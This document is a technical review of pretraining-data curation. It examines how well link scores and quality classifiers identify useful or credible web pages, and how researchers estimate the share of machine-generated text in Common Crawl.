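Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked students to rate 100 documents by the criteria that the Llama model had used. The students' ratings were 0.77 points lower on average. This suggests that the classifiers' scores are high partly because the model that labelled their training data also gave high scores. But the researchers had picked documents whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap for ordinary pages may be smaller.

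The experiment shows a preference for a style, which may or may not be a preference for machine authorship. Separating the two would require human editors to rewrite the same pages in the same style, and the experiment did not include that comparison. It also did not test the DataComp-LM classifier, which is the one the concern about OpenHermes applies to.

There is also evidence that classifiers do not generally give machine-generated text higher scores. A blog post on the Hugging Face study, *synthetic data needs recipes not bigger generators*, reports that text rewritten into some of the formats that trained the best models scored lower than before rewriting. A classifier that gives higher scores to flowing prose may score a table lower, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The post also reports that DataComp-LM scores predict training results moderately well, while FineWeb-Edu scores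 can be misleading.

Higher scores for rewritten text may also be partly deserved. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a mixture of highly rated pages and Wikipedia-style rewrites scored 13.1, compared with 11.8 for the pages alone. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) used rephrasing to raise the average score on another quality scale from 3.28 to 4.26. That increase is unsurprising because the generator was rewarded for high scores during training, but the estimated benefit of training on a document also rose, from 0.01 to 0.32. The original text had little value because the model had already seen it repeatedly, and rewording it restored some of that value.

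### What a filter needs to know

A penalty for machine authorship would have excluded some of the most useful text in these experiments, and it is hard to apply. *Code2Doc* (2025), a dataset of explanations of computer code, flags 2.9% of its samples as possibly machine-written, based on stock phrases and unusually uniform formatting. Such rules miss machine-written text that someone has edited and can flag formulaic human writing.

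Origin remains a useful clue to properties that are harder to check, such as accuracy. To build CuraWeb, Li and colleagues rejected a document if its writing, coherence, completeness or safety fell below a set level. A fluent page of false statements could pass all four checks. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that public filtering pipelines select documents by their format without checking whether the content is correct. Until a filter can check facts, it's reasonable to be more suspicious of a page on a site that publishes thousands of unedited model outputs than of a page with a named editor.

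Redundancy is easier to measure. The rewriting experiments show that a second version of a text can help if its form is new. But deduplication will miss further versions in the same form if their wording differs enough. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) argues that choosing synthetic data well requires judging documents in groups.

Diversity is also a property of the whole corpus. Model collapse begins when rare cases disappear, and no single page causes that. A developer can guard against it by keeping older human text, limiting the total share of text that probably came from models, and checking that rare subjects still appear. Estimating whether each page came from a model helps enforce the limit, even if the estimates are often wrong about individual pages.

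A model's rewrite of a good chemistry page may be excellent training text even if its links deserve little trust, so a developer still needs one correction for the text and another for the links.

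## Measurements of whether link scores track page quality

A training experiment uses a lot of computing to produce one noisy number. It takes less computing to score a large sample of pages with text classifiers and check whether the hosts with good pages also have high link scores. Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, took this approach.

He took 224 random archive files from Common Crawl's crawl of February and March 2024, about 0.25% of the total. After extracting the text and keeping only hosts with at least three pages, he had 3.01 million documents on 532,628 hosts. He scored each document with ten fast text classifiers. Six, including the DataComp-LM classifier, assess quality, and the other four recognise topics such as medicine. For link scores, he used the harmonic centrality and PageRank that Common Crawl publishes for its host graph.

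### Variation between hosts and within them

Any score for a whole host is useful only if pages on the same host resemble each other. Ostendorff therefore split the variance of page scores into a part between hosts and a part within them:

$$\text{host share} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The shares for the ten classifiers ranged from 0.43 to 0.62, where 1 would mean that all pages on a host score the same and 0 that knowing the host does not help predict a page's score.

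A host score, whether it comes from links or from anything else, can therefore capture some of the variation in page scores. But it cannot capture around half of it, because it gives every page on a host the same number, including a university's lecture notes and its canteen menu. Even a score equal to each host's true average would correlate with page scores at only $\sqrt{0.43} \approx 0.66$ to $\sqrt{0.62} \approx 0.79$, so a developer who selects hosts perfectly still needs a text filter for the pages.

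### How well centrality predicts classifier scores

Ostendorff compared each host's link scores with its median score from each quality classifier. This part of the study covered at most 27,910 hosts and added two multilingual classifiers. He measured rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores rank the hosts in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from −0.086 to +0.207 across the twelve classifiers and both link measures.

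These correlations are weak. His figures imply that the more central of two randomly chosen hosts has the higher classifier score between 47% and 57% of the time, depending on the classifier. Having only a few pages per host adds noise, but not enough to explain the weak correlations, since he estimates that a perfect predictor could still reach about 0.9. Harmonic centrality and PageRank satisfy different axioms, but for each classifier their correlations had the same sign and a similar size.

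He also simulated crawls that could fetch only 10% of the sampled pages, taking hosts in a chosen order. A crawl in random order finds about 10% of the good pages, meaning those that score above a threshold. Crawls ordered by harmonic centrality found 0.7 to 1.8 times as many good pages as random crawls, and crawls ordered with perfect knowledge of each host's share of good pages found 4.0 to 8.0 times as many. Ordering by centrality also reduced variety, with 223 top-level domains reached, compared with 422 in random order.

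### The effect of language

Part of the weak correlation comes from mixing languages. The DataComp-LM classifier was trained on English text, yet it gives the median non-English host a score of 0.29 and the median English host 0.0005. English hosts also tend to be more central. Suppose two English hosts have centralities of 8 and 9 and classifier scores of 0.01 and 0.02, while two Japanese hosts have centralities of 5 and 6 and scores of 0.30 and 0.31. The more central host scores higher within each language, but across all four hosts, the more central ones tend to score lower.

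The same thing happens in the real data. These are the correlations between harmonic centrality and some of the quality classifiers:

| Classifier | All hosts | English hosts | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp-LM | −0.083 | +0.064 | +0.017 |
| GneissWeb Quality (IBM) | +0.021 | +0.072 | +0.017 |
| FineWeb-Edu, fast version | +0.122 | +0.237 | +0.023 |
| Nemotron Quality (Nvidia) | +0.167 | +0.127 | +0.012 |
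| FineWeb2-HQ (multilingual) | +0.207 | +0.233 | +0.186 |

Mixing languages can also inflate the correlation between centrality and quality scores. Nvidia's classifier scores English hosts higher, so its correlation over all hosts is higher than in either group alone. The fairest figures come from using each classifier on the languages it was built for. The English classifiers in the table then give correlations of 0.06 to 0.24 among English hosts, and FineWeb2-HQ gives 0.19 among the others. Central hosts therefore seem to have slightly better text, by the classifiers' scores, when we compare hosts in the same language.

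Language also complicates the worst result in the crawl simulation. Crawling in PageRank order found 0.73 times as many good pages as crawling in random order when the DataComp-LM classifier judged quality, and 1.47 times as many when the FineWeb-Edu classifier did. The top tenth of English hosts starts at a median DataComp-LM score of 0.065, while the top tenth of other hosts starts at 0.89. Most of the pages that DataComp-LM counted as good were therefore probably not in English, and an English-language pipeline would have removed them before scoring.

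Ostendorff suggests that language may also explain the negative correlation between incoming links and classifier scores in *Craw4LLM*. This explanation seems doubtful for *Craw4LLM*'s main result, because its simulated crawls used only English pages.

His own breakdown for the DataComp-LM classifier also gives little support to his suggestion that comparing hosts across top-level domains hides a positive relation within each one. The correlation with harmonic centrality is −0.028 among .com and .net hosts (about half the sample), −0.098 among academic hosts and +0.004 among hosts with country domains. However, these groups still mix languages, which could hide a positive relation within them.

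### Sampling a few pages per host

If half of the variation lies between hosts, a crawler can estimate a host's quality fairly well from a few of its pages. Ostendorff found that the share of good pages in a three-page sample had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the share among the host's remaining pages. Sampling five pages raised the correlation to 0.57, and the gains levelled off at around 15 to 20 pages. Three pages predict a host's quality far better than its position in the link graph does.

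He turned this into a crawling rule that fetches three pages from every host, scores them, then fetches everything from the hosts with the best samples until the budget runs out. For example, suppose two hosts have 1,000 pages each, 40% of the pages are good on the first host and 2% on the second, and the budget is 1,000 pages. Dividing the budget equally finds about 210 good pages. Fetching three pages from each host and then spending the rest on the first finds about 400.

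Three pages from each host are usually enough to make this choice. The first host's sample contains more good pages about 76% of the time, the two samples tie 23% of the time, and the second host's sample contains more about 1% of the time.

In the simulations, the rule found up to 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as crawling all hosts to the same depth when budgets were small, and 1.7 times as many when they were large. Crawling the most central hosts fully did barely better than crawling all hosts to the same depth.

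The rule ignores links, so a link farm cannot distort its results. A host's owner could still try to put good pages where the crawler is likely to sample. The simulations sampled only pages that Common Crawl had already chosen to fetch, and they left out hosts with few pages. Three pages may therefore not be enough on an unfamiliar host.

Links are still needed to discover hosts. A central host with poor text may link to excellent pages elsewhere, and the simulations could not measure this benefit because they used a fixed set of pages.

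### Good pages that Common Crawl leaves unfetched

Common Crawl sets its crawl limits by harmonic centrality, so the weak correlations should show up in its crawls. Ostendorff tested this on 5.7 million hosts, using labels marking which fetched pages passed the GneissWeb filter. The fraction of a host's known pages that Common Crawl had fetched correlated at −0.08 with the share of those fetched pages that passed. In six crawls from 2021 to 2024, the correlation ranged from −0.057 to −0.151.

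He then estimated how many good pages the 2024 crawl had missed. If Common Crawl has recorded 1,000 addresses on a host and fetched 100 of them, and 20 of those passed the filter, the estimate for the other 900 is $900 \times 0.2 = 180$ good pages. The total across all hosts is 58 million good pages, or roughly 58 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens per page. The missed pages equal about 2% of a monthly crawl.

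The estimate assumes that unfetched pages on a host are as good as the fetched ones. The two groups may differ, because Common Crawl ranks pages within a domain partly by links. Some known addresses may also lead to duplicates or to no page at all. The total is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

According to the same estimate, 62% of the missed pages are on 369,534 hosts (6.5% of the total) that Common Crawl had crawled less fully than most and whose pages passed unusually often. British hosts account for 23% of all missed pages, and news publishers and scholarly archives are prominent among the hosts that Ostendorff could categorise. Some of these hosts may be less promising than they look, because a host with few fetched pages can have a high pass rate by chance. Fetching a few hundred pages from each would be a simple test.

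### Disagreement between classifiers

The study's main limitation is that Ostendorff judged pages only by classifier scores and trained no language model on the pages his rules selected. A crawler that follows the scores may also neglect languages, regions and kinds of writing that the classifiers underrate.

On the same 462,494 documents, the DataComp-LM classifier and Nvidia's quality classifier had a rank correlation of −0.46, so no link score could have a strong positive correlation with both. Language probably accounts for much of the negative correlation, since the DataComp-LM classifier scores non-English hosts higher and Nvidia's scores English hosts higher. But developers use both classifiers for the same purpose, and the two would have chosen very different pages from this sample.

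The correlations may therefore be weak because links carry little information about sources, or because they carry information about something these classifiers don't measure. Research on spam, factual accuracy and credibility can help distinguish these explanations, because it compares links with other standards.

### Spam, accuracy and prominence

In *Know your Neighbors*, Castillo, Donato and colleagues (2006) trained decision trees to detect spam among about 11,400 British hosts, using labels from volunteers. The trees used 140 link features, such as link counts, PageRank and TrustRank, and 96 text features, such as word counts and how well a page compresses.

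| Features | Spam found | Normal hosts wrongly flagged | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 79.4% | 9.0% | 0.659 |
| Text only | 64.9% | 3.7% | 0.683 |
| Both | 78.7% | 5.7% | 0.723 |

Links found a larger share of the spam than text did, but they also produced more than twice as many false alarms. Text had the better F-measure, which combines the share of spam found with the share of flagged hosts that really are spam. Ostendorff cites this work as showing that links identify spam better than text does, but that is true only of the share of spam found.

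The biggest improvement after that came from looking at a host's neighbours. For more than 85% of spam hosts, over 70% of the labelled hosts linking to them were also spam, while for more than 75% of normal hosts, under 20% were. Castillo and colleagues gave the classifier the average spam prediction for each host's neighbours as an extra feature and repeated the process once. The classifier then detected 88.4% of spam with a false positive rate of 6.3%, for an F-measure of 0.763.

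Prominence is much less informative about accuracy. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), by researchers at Google, estimated websites' accuracy from facts that software had extracted from them, such as people's nationalities. For 2,000 random websites, these estimates were almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. The team also manually checked 100 sites with high accuracy scores and judged 85 to be trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method can only assess sites that state simple facts, so it doesn't cover essays or tutorials.

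*A Golden Age* (2023) found that in Common Crawl's graph, each group of conspiracy-theory sites it studied was more central on average than the average website, by both harmonic centrality and PageRank. The average is a low standard, since even a small Florida magazine ranked above 78% of sites by harmonic centrality. Still, a filter that removes only obscure sites will keep many conspiracy sites.

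Link patterns can still identify disinformation sites. *Domain-Level Detection and Disruption of Disinformation* (2022) examined links among 5,396 ordinary domains and 2,435 that spread disinformation. The disinformation sites often linked to one another, while ordinary sites seldom linked to them. A classifier that used only these links was right 95.1% of the time, compared with 69% for always guessing "ordinary".

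### Predicting credibility from the link graph

Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues (2025), in *CrediBench*, tested this idea on a much larger graph. They built monthly domain graphs from Common Crawl and dropped domains with very few links. The graph for December 2024 had 45 million domains and a billion links. They used two sets of labels:

- Ratings from 0 to 1 for about 11,500 domains, mostly news sites. These come from *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, which combined the ratings of six expert sources. The experts largely agreed, and the combined score explains almost 70% of the variation in their ratings.
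- A label of reliable or unreliable for about 662,000 domains. Most come from collections of phishing sites, which imitate real websites to steal passwords, and of legitimate sites for comparison.

Their main model is a graph neural network. It gives each domain a list of numbers and repeatedly combines the list with those of linked domains, and training adjusts how the lists combine until the output fits the labels. In the version that uses only links, the lists start out random, so all useful information has to come from the pattern of links. For the text version, a language model turns a sample of each domain's pages into a list of numbers. The table shows the best result of each kind on domains kept out of training:

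| Information used | Correct labels, reliable or unreliable | Average error on expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant guess) | 53.0% | 0.167 |
| Simple link features, such as link counts | 56.0% | 0.145 |
| Pattern of links | 68.9% | 0.128 |
| Text | 72.8% | 0.118 |
| Pattern of links and text | 83.6% | 0.111 |
| Pattern of links and text over three months | 85.0% | 0.107 |

The pattern of links is clearly informative, though less so than text. Links and text together predict the reliability labels much better than either does alone, so links must carry information that the text model does not capture. Adding links to text improves predictions of the expert ratings only a little.

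The row for simple link features comes from a reduced version of an earlier model. *A data-driven approach to supporting fact-checking and mitigating misinformation and disinformation* (2026) describes the full model and reports that features based on PageRank reduced its error more than any others. Kondrup and colleagues rebuilt it with only the features they could compute from their own data. The reduced version did worse than the network, which fits the spam results in that the identity of the domains linking to a site matters more than their number.

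The links-only network, trained on October's graph, labelled 73.0% of October's test domains correctly but only 47.5% of November's, which is no better than guessing. With text added, accuracy hardly changed, from 81.4% to 81.2%. Kondrup and colleagues attribute the links-only network's drop to rapid change in the graph, since only 19% of all links appeared in all three months they compared. But centrality is much more stable. Ostendorff found rank correlations of 0.85 or more between hosts' link scores in graphs up to 15 months apart. The random starting numbers may also have contributed to the links-only network's drop. If each month's graph got new ones, what the network had learned about particular neighbours would no longer apply.

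What counts as "credible" also depends heavily on the labels. A model trained only on misinformation lists classified 47.1% of the full test set correctly, while one trained only on phishing lists reached 76.4%. A high score on the full set is therefore mainly evidence that a model can recognise phishing.

### Whether links fit credibility better than training value

These studies don't show that links predict credibility better than they predict usefulness for training, because their methods differed too much for a fair comparison. Ostendorff tested two existing measures of prominence without fitting them to classifier scores, while Kondrup and colleagues trained a network on thousands of labels and let it learn from the identity of the linking sites. Where the credibility studies used simpler measures, the results were closer to Ostendorff's. Link counts and similar features raised accuracy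 by only three points over a constant guess, and PageRank was almost unrelated to factual accuracy.

There is still good reason to expect a difference, because links are more likely to reflect a source's reputation than the training value of its text. Whether a site is phishing, spam or disinformation depends on what its owner is trying to do, and honest site owners avoid linking to such sites if they recognise them. But few people link to a page because its wording would help a language model learn. A plain explanation of fractions on an obscure school website may be ideal training text, but most people who could link to it already understand fractions.

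A direct test would be to train the same network to predict a host's average classifier score instead of its credibility. *Craw4LLM* found that the classifier scores of linked pages are correlated, which suggests that the network would predict this average better than harmonic centrality does. To be useful, it would also have to predict the average better than the scores of three pages sampled from the host, which require no link graph.

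## Surveys of machine-generated text across the link graph

A link score could also help a developer avoid machine-generated text, if that text is mainly on poorly linked sites. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that 24% of the pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. They put the share at 11.6% on the most central domains in the link graph and 27.5% on the least central.

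### How the survey sampled pages

Visokay and colleagues used all 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026. In each one, they ranked the domains by PageRank, divided them into six tiers, and sampled about 20,000 domains and a random set of pages from each domain. They included every domain in the top tier, about 900, because a simple random sample would have included almost none of them. They weighted the results so that each kind of page counted in proportion to how common it actually was.

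| Tier | Domains, by PageRank | Share of pages, August 2026 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Best-linked 0.001% | 2.7% | WordPress.org, Yahoo, the Internet Archive |
| Upper-middle, Middle, Lower-middle | Rest of the best-linked 1% | 26.7% | Universities, national news outlets, government bodies |
| Bottom, Tail | Remaining 99% | 70.5% | A dog-walking service, a hair salon, a rabbit breeder |

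The sample contains 5.1 million pages on about 506,000 domains. It includes only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, because detectors are unreliable on short passages. About 58% of the pages Common Crawl fetched meet this condition.

### Correcting for detector errors

Visokay and colleagues ran two detectors, which are models that estimate whether a text came from a language model. They ran Open Pangram, which learned from labelled examples, on every page. They also ran Binoculars on pages with English text, where it measured how predictable the text was to a pair of language models.

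Both detectors miss some machine-generated pages and flag some human ones. If a detector catches a fraction $s$ of machine-generated pages and wrongly flags a fraction $f$ of human-written pages, the true share $\theta$ follows from the share it flags:

$$\text{flagged} = s\,\theta + f\,(1-\theta), \qquad \theta = \frac{\text{flagged} - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a detector flags 20% of a group of pages and its false positive rate $f$ is 4.5%. The true share of machine-generated pages is 23% if the detector catches 72% of them, and 18% if it catches 93%.

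The team measured false alarms on the 30 snapshots from before 2022. Very little web text came from language models then, so almost every flag was a mistake. As a check, they ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of these pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

Open Pangram's false-alarm rate was 4.5% on English pages and 28.5% on pages that mixed English with another language. On English pages, the rate rose with centrality, from 2.7% in the lowest tier to 7.9% in the top tier. Uncorrected flag rates would therefore make the tiers look more alike than they are. If the detector caught 93% of machine-generated pages in both tiers, true shares of 27.5% in the lowest tier and 11.6% in the top tier would produce flag rates of about 28% and 18%.

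The catch rate is harder to measure because nobody has a labelled sample of recent web pages. The team used collections of texts with known origins, leaving out those that overlapped with a detector's training data. Open Pangram caught 72% of the machine-generated texts in RAID, an English benchmark that mostly uses models from around 2023, and 36% of those in a set covering other languages.

A statistical model then estimates the error rates and the true shares together and allows each detector's error rates to change once after 2021. The parameters that Visokay and colleagues report imply that Open Pangram has since caught about 93% of machine-generated English pages. If the true detection rate were closer to 72%, their estimate of the machine-generated share of English pages would be about 43% instead of 33%.

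The results depend mostly on Open Pangram, one of the two detectors, because the other, Binoculars, flagged human and machine-generated text at nearly the same rate on real web pages.

The estimates also depend on an assumption that the data can't test, because a rise in flags after 2021 could come from more machine-generated text or from more false alarms by the detector. Visokay and colleagues report an interval of 22.9% to 24.4% for August 2026, and 14 alternative versions of the model gave estimates of 22.3% to 24.2%. But the estimate rose to 27.7% when they kept the error rates fixed, and fell to between 9% and 22% in a small trial that let the false-alarm rate drift continuously. The published interval is therefore too narrow to cover the full uncertainty about the level of machine-generated text.

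### The gradient from central to remote domains

The share of pages with machine-generated text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from February 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026. The share rose in every tier, and in August 2026 each tier had a higher share than the one above it.

Differences in language, page length and top-level domain explain little of this gradient. The tiers differ in all three, and each is related to how common machine-generated text is. When the team gave every tier the same mix of languages, lengths and domains, the share still rose from 11.1% in the top tier to 26.7% in the lowest.

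The two lowest tiers account for 79% of the overall increase since December 2021, but they also hold 70.5% of the pages, so an even rise across the web would have put their contribution at about 70.5%. The growth within each group is more informative: the share rose by 24.0 points in the two lowest tiers and by 16.0 points in the other four.

Differences in the detectors' catch rate between tiers seem unlikely to explain the whole gradient, although they could account for part of it. The statistical model assumes that, within a language, the catch rate is the same in every tier. If central sites use newer language models or edit their output more, Open Pangram may miss more machine-generated text there. But to produce the whole gradient, it would have to catch such text only about half as often in the top tier as in the lowest. The tiers also kept the same order in every version of the statistical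 model that the team considered credible, with the top tier's share between 10.4% and 12.0% and the lowest tier's between 25.8% and 28.3%.

Some error probably remains in every tier. For 2019, before any chatbot was in wide use, the model still estimated the share at 0.8% to 4.9%, depending on the tier. The team also treated pages from one domain as independent once their language, length, tier and top-level domain were known. Pages on a domain tend to share an editorial policy, so the real uncertainty is larger, especially in the top tier, which has about 900 domains.

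The survey also describes Common Crawl's archive, which differs from the web because the crawler fetches less from poorly linked domains. If the pages the crawler leaves out resemble those it fetches from the same tiers, the share on the whole web is above 24%. The archive is the more useful population for most developers to study because their corpora start from it.

### What a filter by PageRank tier would keep

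Keeping only the top tier to avoid machine-generated text leaves a developer with 2.7% of the eligible pages, and about one in nine of those still contains machine-generated text. A looser filter could keep the four highest tiers. Visokay and colleagues don't give a combined share for those tiers, but their growth figures allow an estimate. If the four tiers started at the overall December 2021 share of 1.9% and rose by 16.0 points, they are now at about 18%.

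| Pages kept | Share of all pages | Of the pages kept, share with machine-generated text | Human-written pages kept | Machine-generated pages kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tiers | 100% | 24% | 100% | 100% |
| Four highest tiers | 29.5% | About 18% | 32% | 22% |
| Top tier | 2.7% | 11.6% | 3% | 1% |

The looser filter discards more than two thirds of the human-written pages but reduces the machine-generated share only from 24% to 18%. Deleting the same number of pages at random would keep 29.5% of each kind, so the filter is only slightly better than chance at telling them apart.

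A developer could instead sample pages in proportion to PageRank. The top tier would then supply about 30% of the sample, based on its average share of total PageRank since 2019. The survey gives the exact percentage of machine-generated pages for three of the six tiers. The percentages for the other three must lie between 13.2% and 27.5%, because the percentage increases from tier to tier. The sample would therefore contain between 16% and 21% machine-generated pages.

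The ending of a site's name separates pages better than its PageRank tier does:

| Group of pages, August 2026 | Share with machine-generated text |
|---|---|
| Top PageRank tier | 11.6% |
| Lowest PageRank tier | 27.5% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .com | 29.5% |

The share on .com pages is about five times the share on .gov or .edu pages, while the share in the lowest PageRank tier is 2.4 times the share in the top tier. After adjusting for language, length and centrality, the .com share is still at least 3.5 times the .gov or .edu share. The adjusted comparison is less certain because many of the required combinations of language, length and centrality are rare on .gov and .edu sites, so the model had to predict the shares for them.

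Selecting only .edu and .gov pages also keeps about as much text as selecting the top tier. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, sampled 490,000 English pages from Common Crawl, and about 4% were on .edu or .gov sites. The study found an even wider gap than Visokay and colleagues did. In the first half of 2026, its detector flagged 9.4% of .com pages, 1.0% of .edu pages and 0.8% of .gov pages.

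A likely reason is that only approved institutions can register a .gov or .edu name, while anyone can link to a site. But both endings belong almost entirely to American institutions. A filter that required them would exclude the University of Tokyo and the British government, so it is better to give sites with these endings extra baseline weight than to exclude sites without them. PageRank still adds some information beyond the ending, since the gradient remains when every tier has the same mix of top-level domains.

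Two routine filters, for language and length, have the opposite effect and raise the share of machine-generated text. Such text appears on 32.8% of pages that are only in English, compared with 17.0% of pages with no English, and on 30.2% of pages with at least 300 words, compared with 15.2% of those with fewer than 150. A developer who keeps only long English pages therefore gets a larger machine-generated share than the crawl had. If language makes the same relative difference in every tier, about one in six English pages in the top tier contains machine-generated text. The figures for language and length are less reliable than the gradient, because Open Pangram performs worse outside English and the model is based on the assumption that it detects short and long machine-generated pages equally well.

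A detector removes machine-generated text far better than a link score does. Among English pages, dropping everything that Open Pangram flags would cut the machine-generated share from 33% to about 13% if the detector catches 72% of machine-generated pages, or to 3% if it catches 93%. Either way, more than 95% of the human-written pages would remain. Visokay and colleagues report that the detector processes 30 pages per second, so one copy would need about 600 days for a snapshot with 1.6 billion eligible pages. A large developer could run thousands of copies at once. Developers may not want to remove all this text, though, because rewritten pages improved several of the models described earlier.

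### Why other surveys give different figures

Published estimates of the machine-generated share range from 10% to 50%, largely because they measure different things:

| Survey | Pages counted | Detector output | How edited text counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | Corrected | Included | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | Corrected | Included | 33% |
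| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | Raw | Included above a threshold | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | Raw | Included above a threshold | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | English pages new to the Internet Archive, mid-2025 | Raw | Included | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | Raw, average of three detectors | Included if it makes up most of the article | 50% |

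The largest difference is between old and new pages. A crawl in 2026 collects many pages that people wrote ten years earlier, which lower the overall machine-generated share. Bestvater and colleagues found that the share rises from 10% to 35% when they count only pages dated after November 2022. However, according to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date. News sites and blogs are more likely to date their pages than shops are, so the 35% may not apply to new pages in general.

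Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, reached the same figure using a different method. They took 33 monthly samples of pages that the Internet Archive first saved between August 2022 and May 2025. They ran a commercial detector on the longest paragraph of each page, skipping pages where that paragraph had fewer than 100 words. In their own tests, the detector made no errors on texts of more than 50 words, but those tests used only 20 human and 20 machine-generated texts for each length, and no OpenAI model newer than GPT-4o.

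Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* has the highest figure because it counts only articles. Graphite, a marketing agency, selected 55,400 English pages from Common Crawl that had a publication date and the hidden code that labels a page as an article for search engines. Marketing sites often add such labels, so they may be overrepresented. Using raw detector output is probably not a serious problem here, because Graphite tested its three detectors on articles it had generated with GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and on average each missed less than 2% of them, though the tests used one simple prompt and no human editing. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* notes that many writers use a model for only part of the work, such as an outline or a first draft, which makes any division into human and AI articles somewhat arbitrary.

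The gap between 10% and 33% for English pages is harder to explain, because Bestvater and colleagues also used Open Pangram and Common Crawl. Part of it comes from the choice of pages, since Visokay and colleagues left out pages with too little text. If those pages contained no machine-generated text, the share of all English pages would be about 19%. Correcting for missed pages also matters, but if the detector caught 72% of machine-generated pages and wrongly flagged 1% of the others, the Pew figure would rise only from 10% to about 13%.

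The estimates may also differ because the teams gave the detector different text. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate, while the Pew team used Common Crawl's plain-text files, which include a lot of it. A machine-generated article surrounded by ordinary menu text may fall below the threshold. The Pew team compared Open Pangram with a newer commercial version on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96% of them. This check would not reveal a problem with the menus if both versions read the same text. Overall, the surveys agree much more on where machine-generated text is common than on how much there is.

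The two surveys also seem to disagree about the trend. Graphite found that the machine-generated share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found faster growth across all pages in the same period. Even if the machine-generated share of new pages is constant, the overall share can keep rising, but by less each year. Suppose new pages replace 15% of the crawl each year and half of them are machine-generated. The overall share then grows by 6 percentage points a year when it is 10%, and by 3.9 points when it is 24%.

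Faster growth therefore needs another explanation. Site owners may be using models more to write pages that aren't articles, such as product descriptions, or to rewrite old pages. The detector's false-alarm rate may also have risen. The survey data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

### From pages to links

All of these surveys count pages, but theorems about link scores concern links. No study appears to have measured what share of the web's links a language model wrote or chose. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) looks for whole websites dominated by machine-generated text, but it classifies them using their text rather than their outgoing links.

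The share of pages with machine-generated text is a poor proxy for how much models influence link-based scores. A shop may use a model to write its product descriptions even though a designer chose every link in the menu years earlier. Somebody may also write an article by hand and ask a model for a list of further reading. Pages also differ greatly in how many links they have and how much each link counts.

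In the PageRank calculation above, pages with machine-generated text hold roughly 16% to 21% of the total score, if each domain's score is spread evenly over its pages. PageRank passes on the same fraction of every linking page's score, so these pages would supply a similar share of the influence that links carry. The share directed by models could be much smaller, because most of these links may come from templates. It could also be larger if models generate many of the links on pages that people wrote.

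Dolezal and colleagues came closest to measuring links. They expected machine-generated articles to cite fewer sources, so they counted the links per 1,000 words in the body of each page and compared the monthly averages with the share of machine-generated text. The correlation was negative, as they expected, but at −0.12 it was not statistically significant. With only 33 months of data, a correlation had to be stronger than about −0.34 to be significant, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Their counts also included links between pages on the same site, which a host or domain graph ignores.

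In the same study, pages that the detector flagged as machine-generated were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than unflagged pages were, though both groups had low similarity scores. If the flagged pages' links are also more alike, the correlation $r$ between the errors in those links would be higher, and additional links would add less evidence. A survey could test whether the links are more alike by comparing the outgoing links of flagged and unflagged pages on the same subject. Common Crawl's archives contain the text and links needed for this.

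## Cases of machine-made links

Researchers have documented individual cases in which machine-generated sites give or receive links. A link score treats a link as somebody's judgement of its target. In these cases, nobody made that judgement, somebody paid for it, or it was about a site that no longer exists.

### How DeGenTWeb labels whole sites

The largest collection of cases comes from *DeGenTWeb*, a system that looks for websites whose prose a language model mostly wrote, with little human input. Detectors often misjudge a single page, but the mistakes matter less when a site has many pages from the same writer. The system therefore labels a site from 15 of its pages:

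1. It extracts each page's main text. It keeps English pages with at least 200 tokens of continuous prose and drops those that mostly repeat text from elsewhere on the site.
2. It runs Binoculars, the open detector that Visokay and colleagues also used, on each page. A low score means that the text looks machine-generated.
3. It takes nine percentiles of the scores, from the 10th to the 90th, and a simple classifier turns them into one label for the site.

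The team tested the classifier on 10,000 sites archived in 2014 and on 1,172 altered copies, in which a model had replaced the main text using only a short description of it. In nine out of ten trials, the classifier mislabelled at most 0.12% of the human-written sites and missed at most 1.5% of the machine-generated ones. When given one page per site instead of 15, it missed up to 15.2%. The false alarms included a site that hosts the Bible, because detectors tend to flag text that language models have memorised.

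The system labelled 7.3% of 117,069 sites from Common Crawl's archives of 2020 to July 2026 as dominated by machine-generated text. The paper's main estimate is 20.9% for early 2026, up from 2.0% in late 2022. These dated figures seem to describe new sites, because the team dated each site by its earliest sampled page. The early 2026 group has only 2,839 sites. The survey also leaves out most small sites, since only 9% of the sites the team first drew had 15 usable pages.

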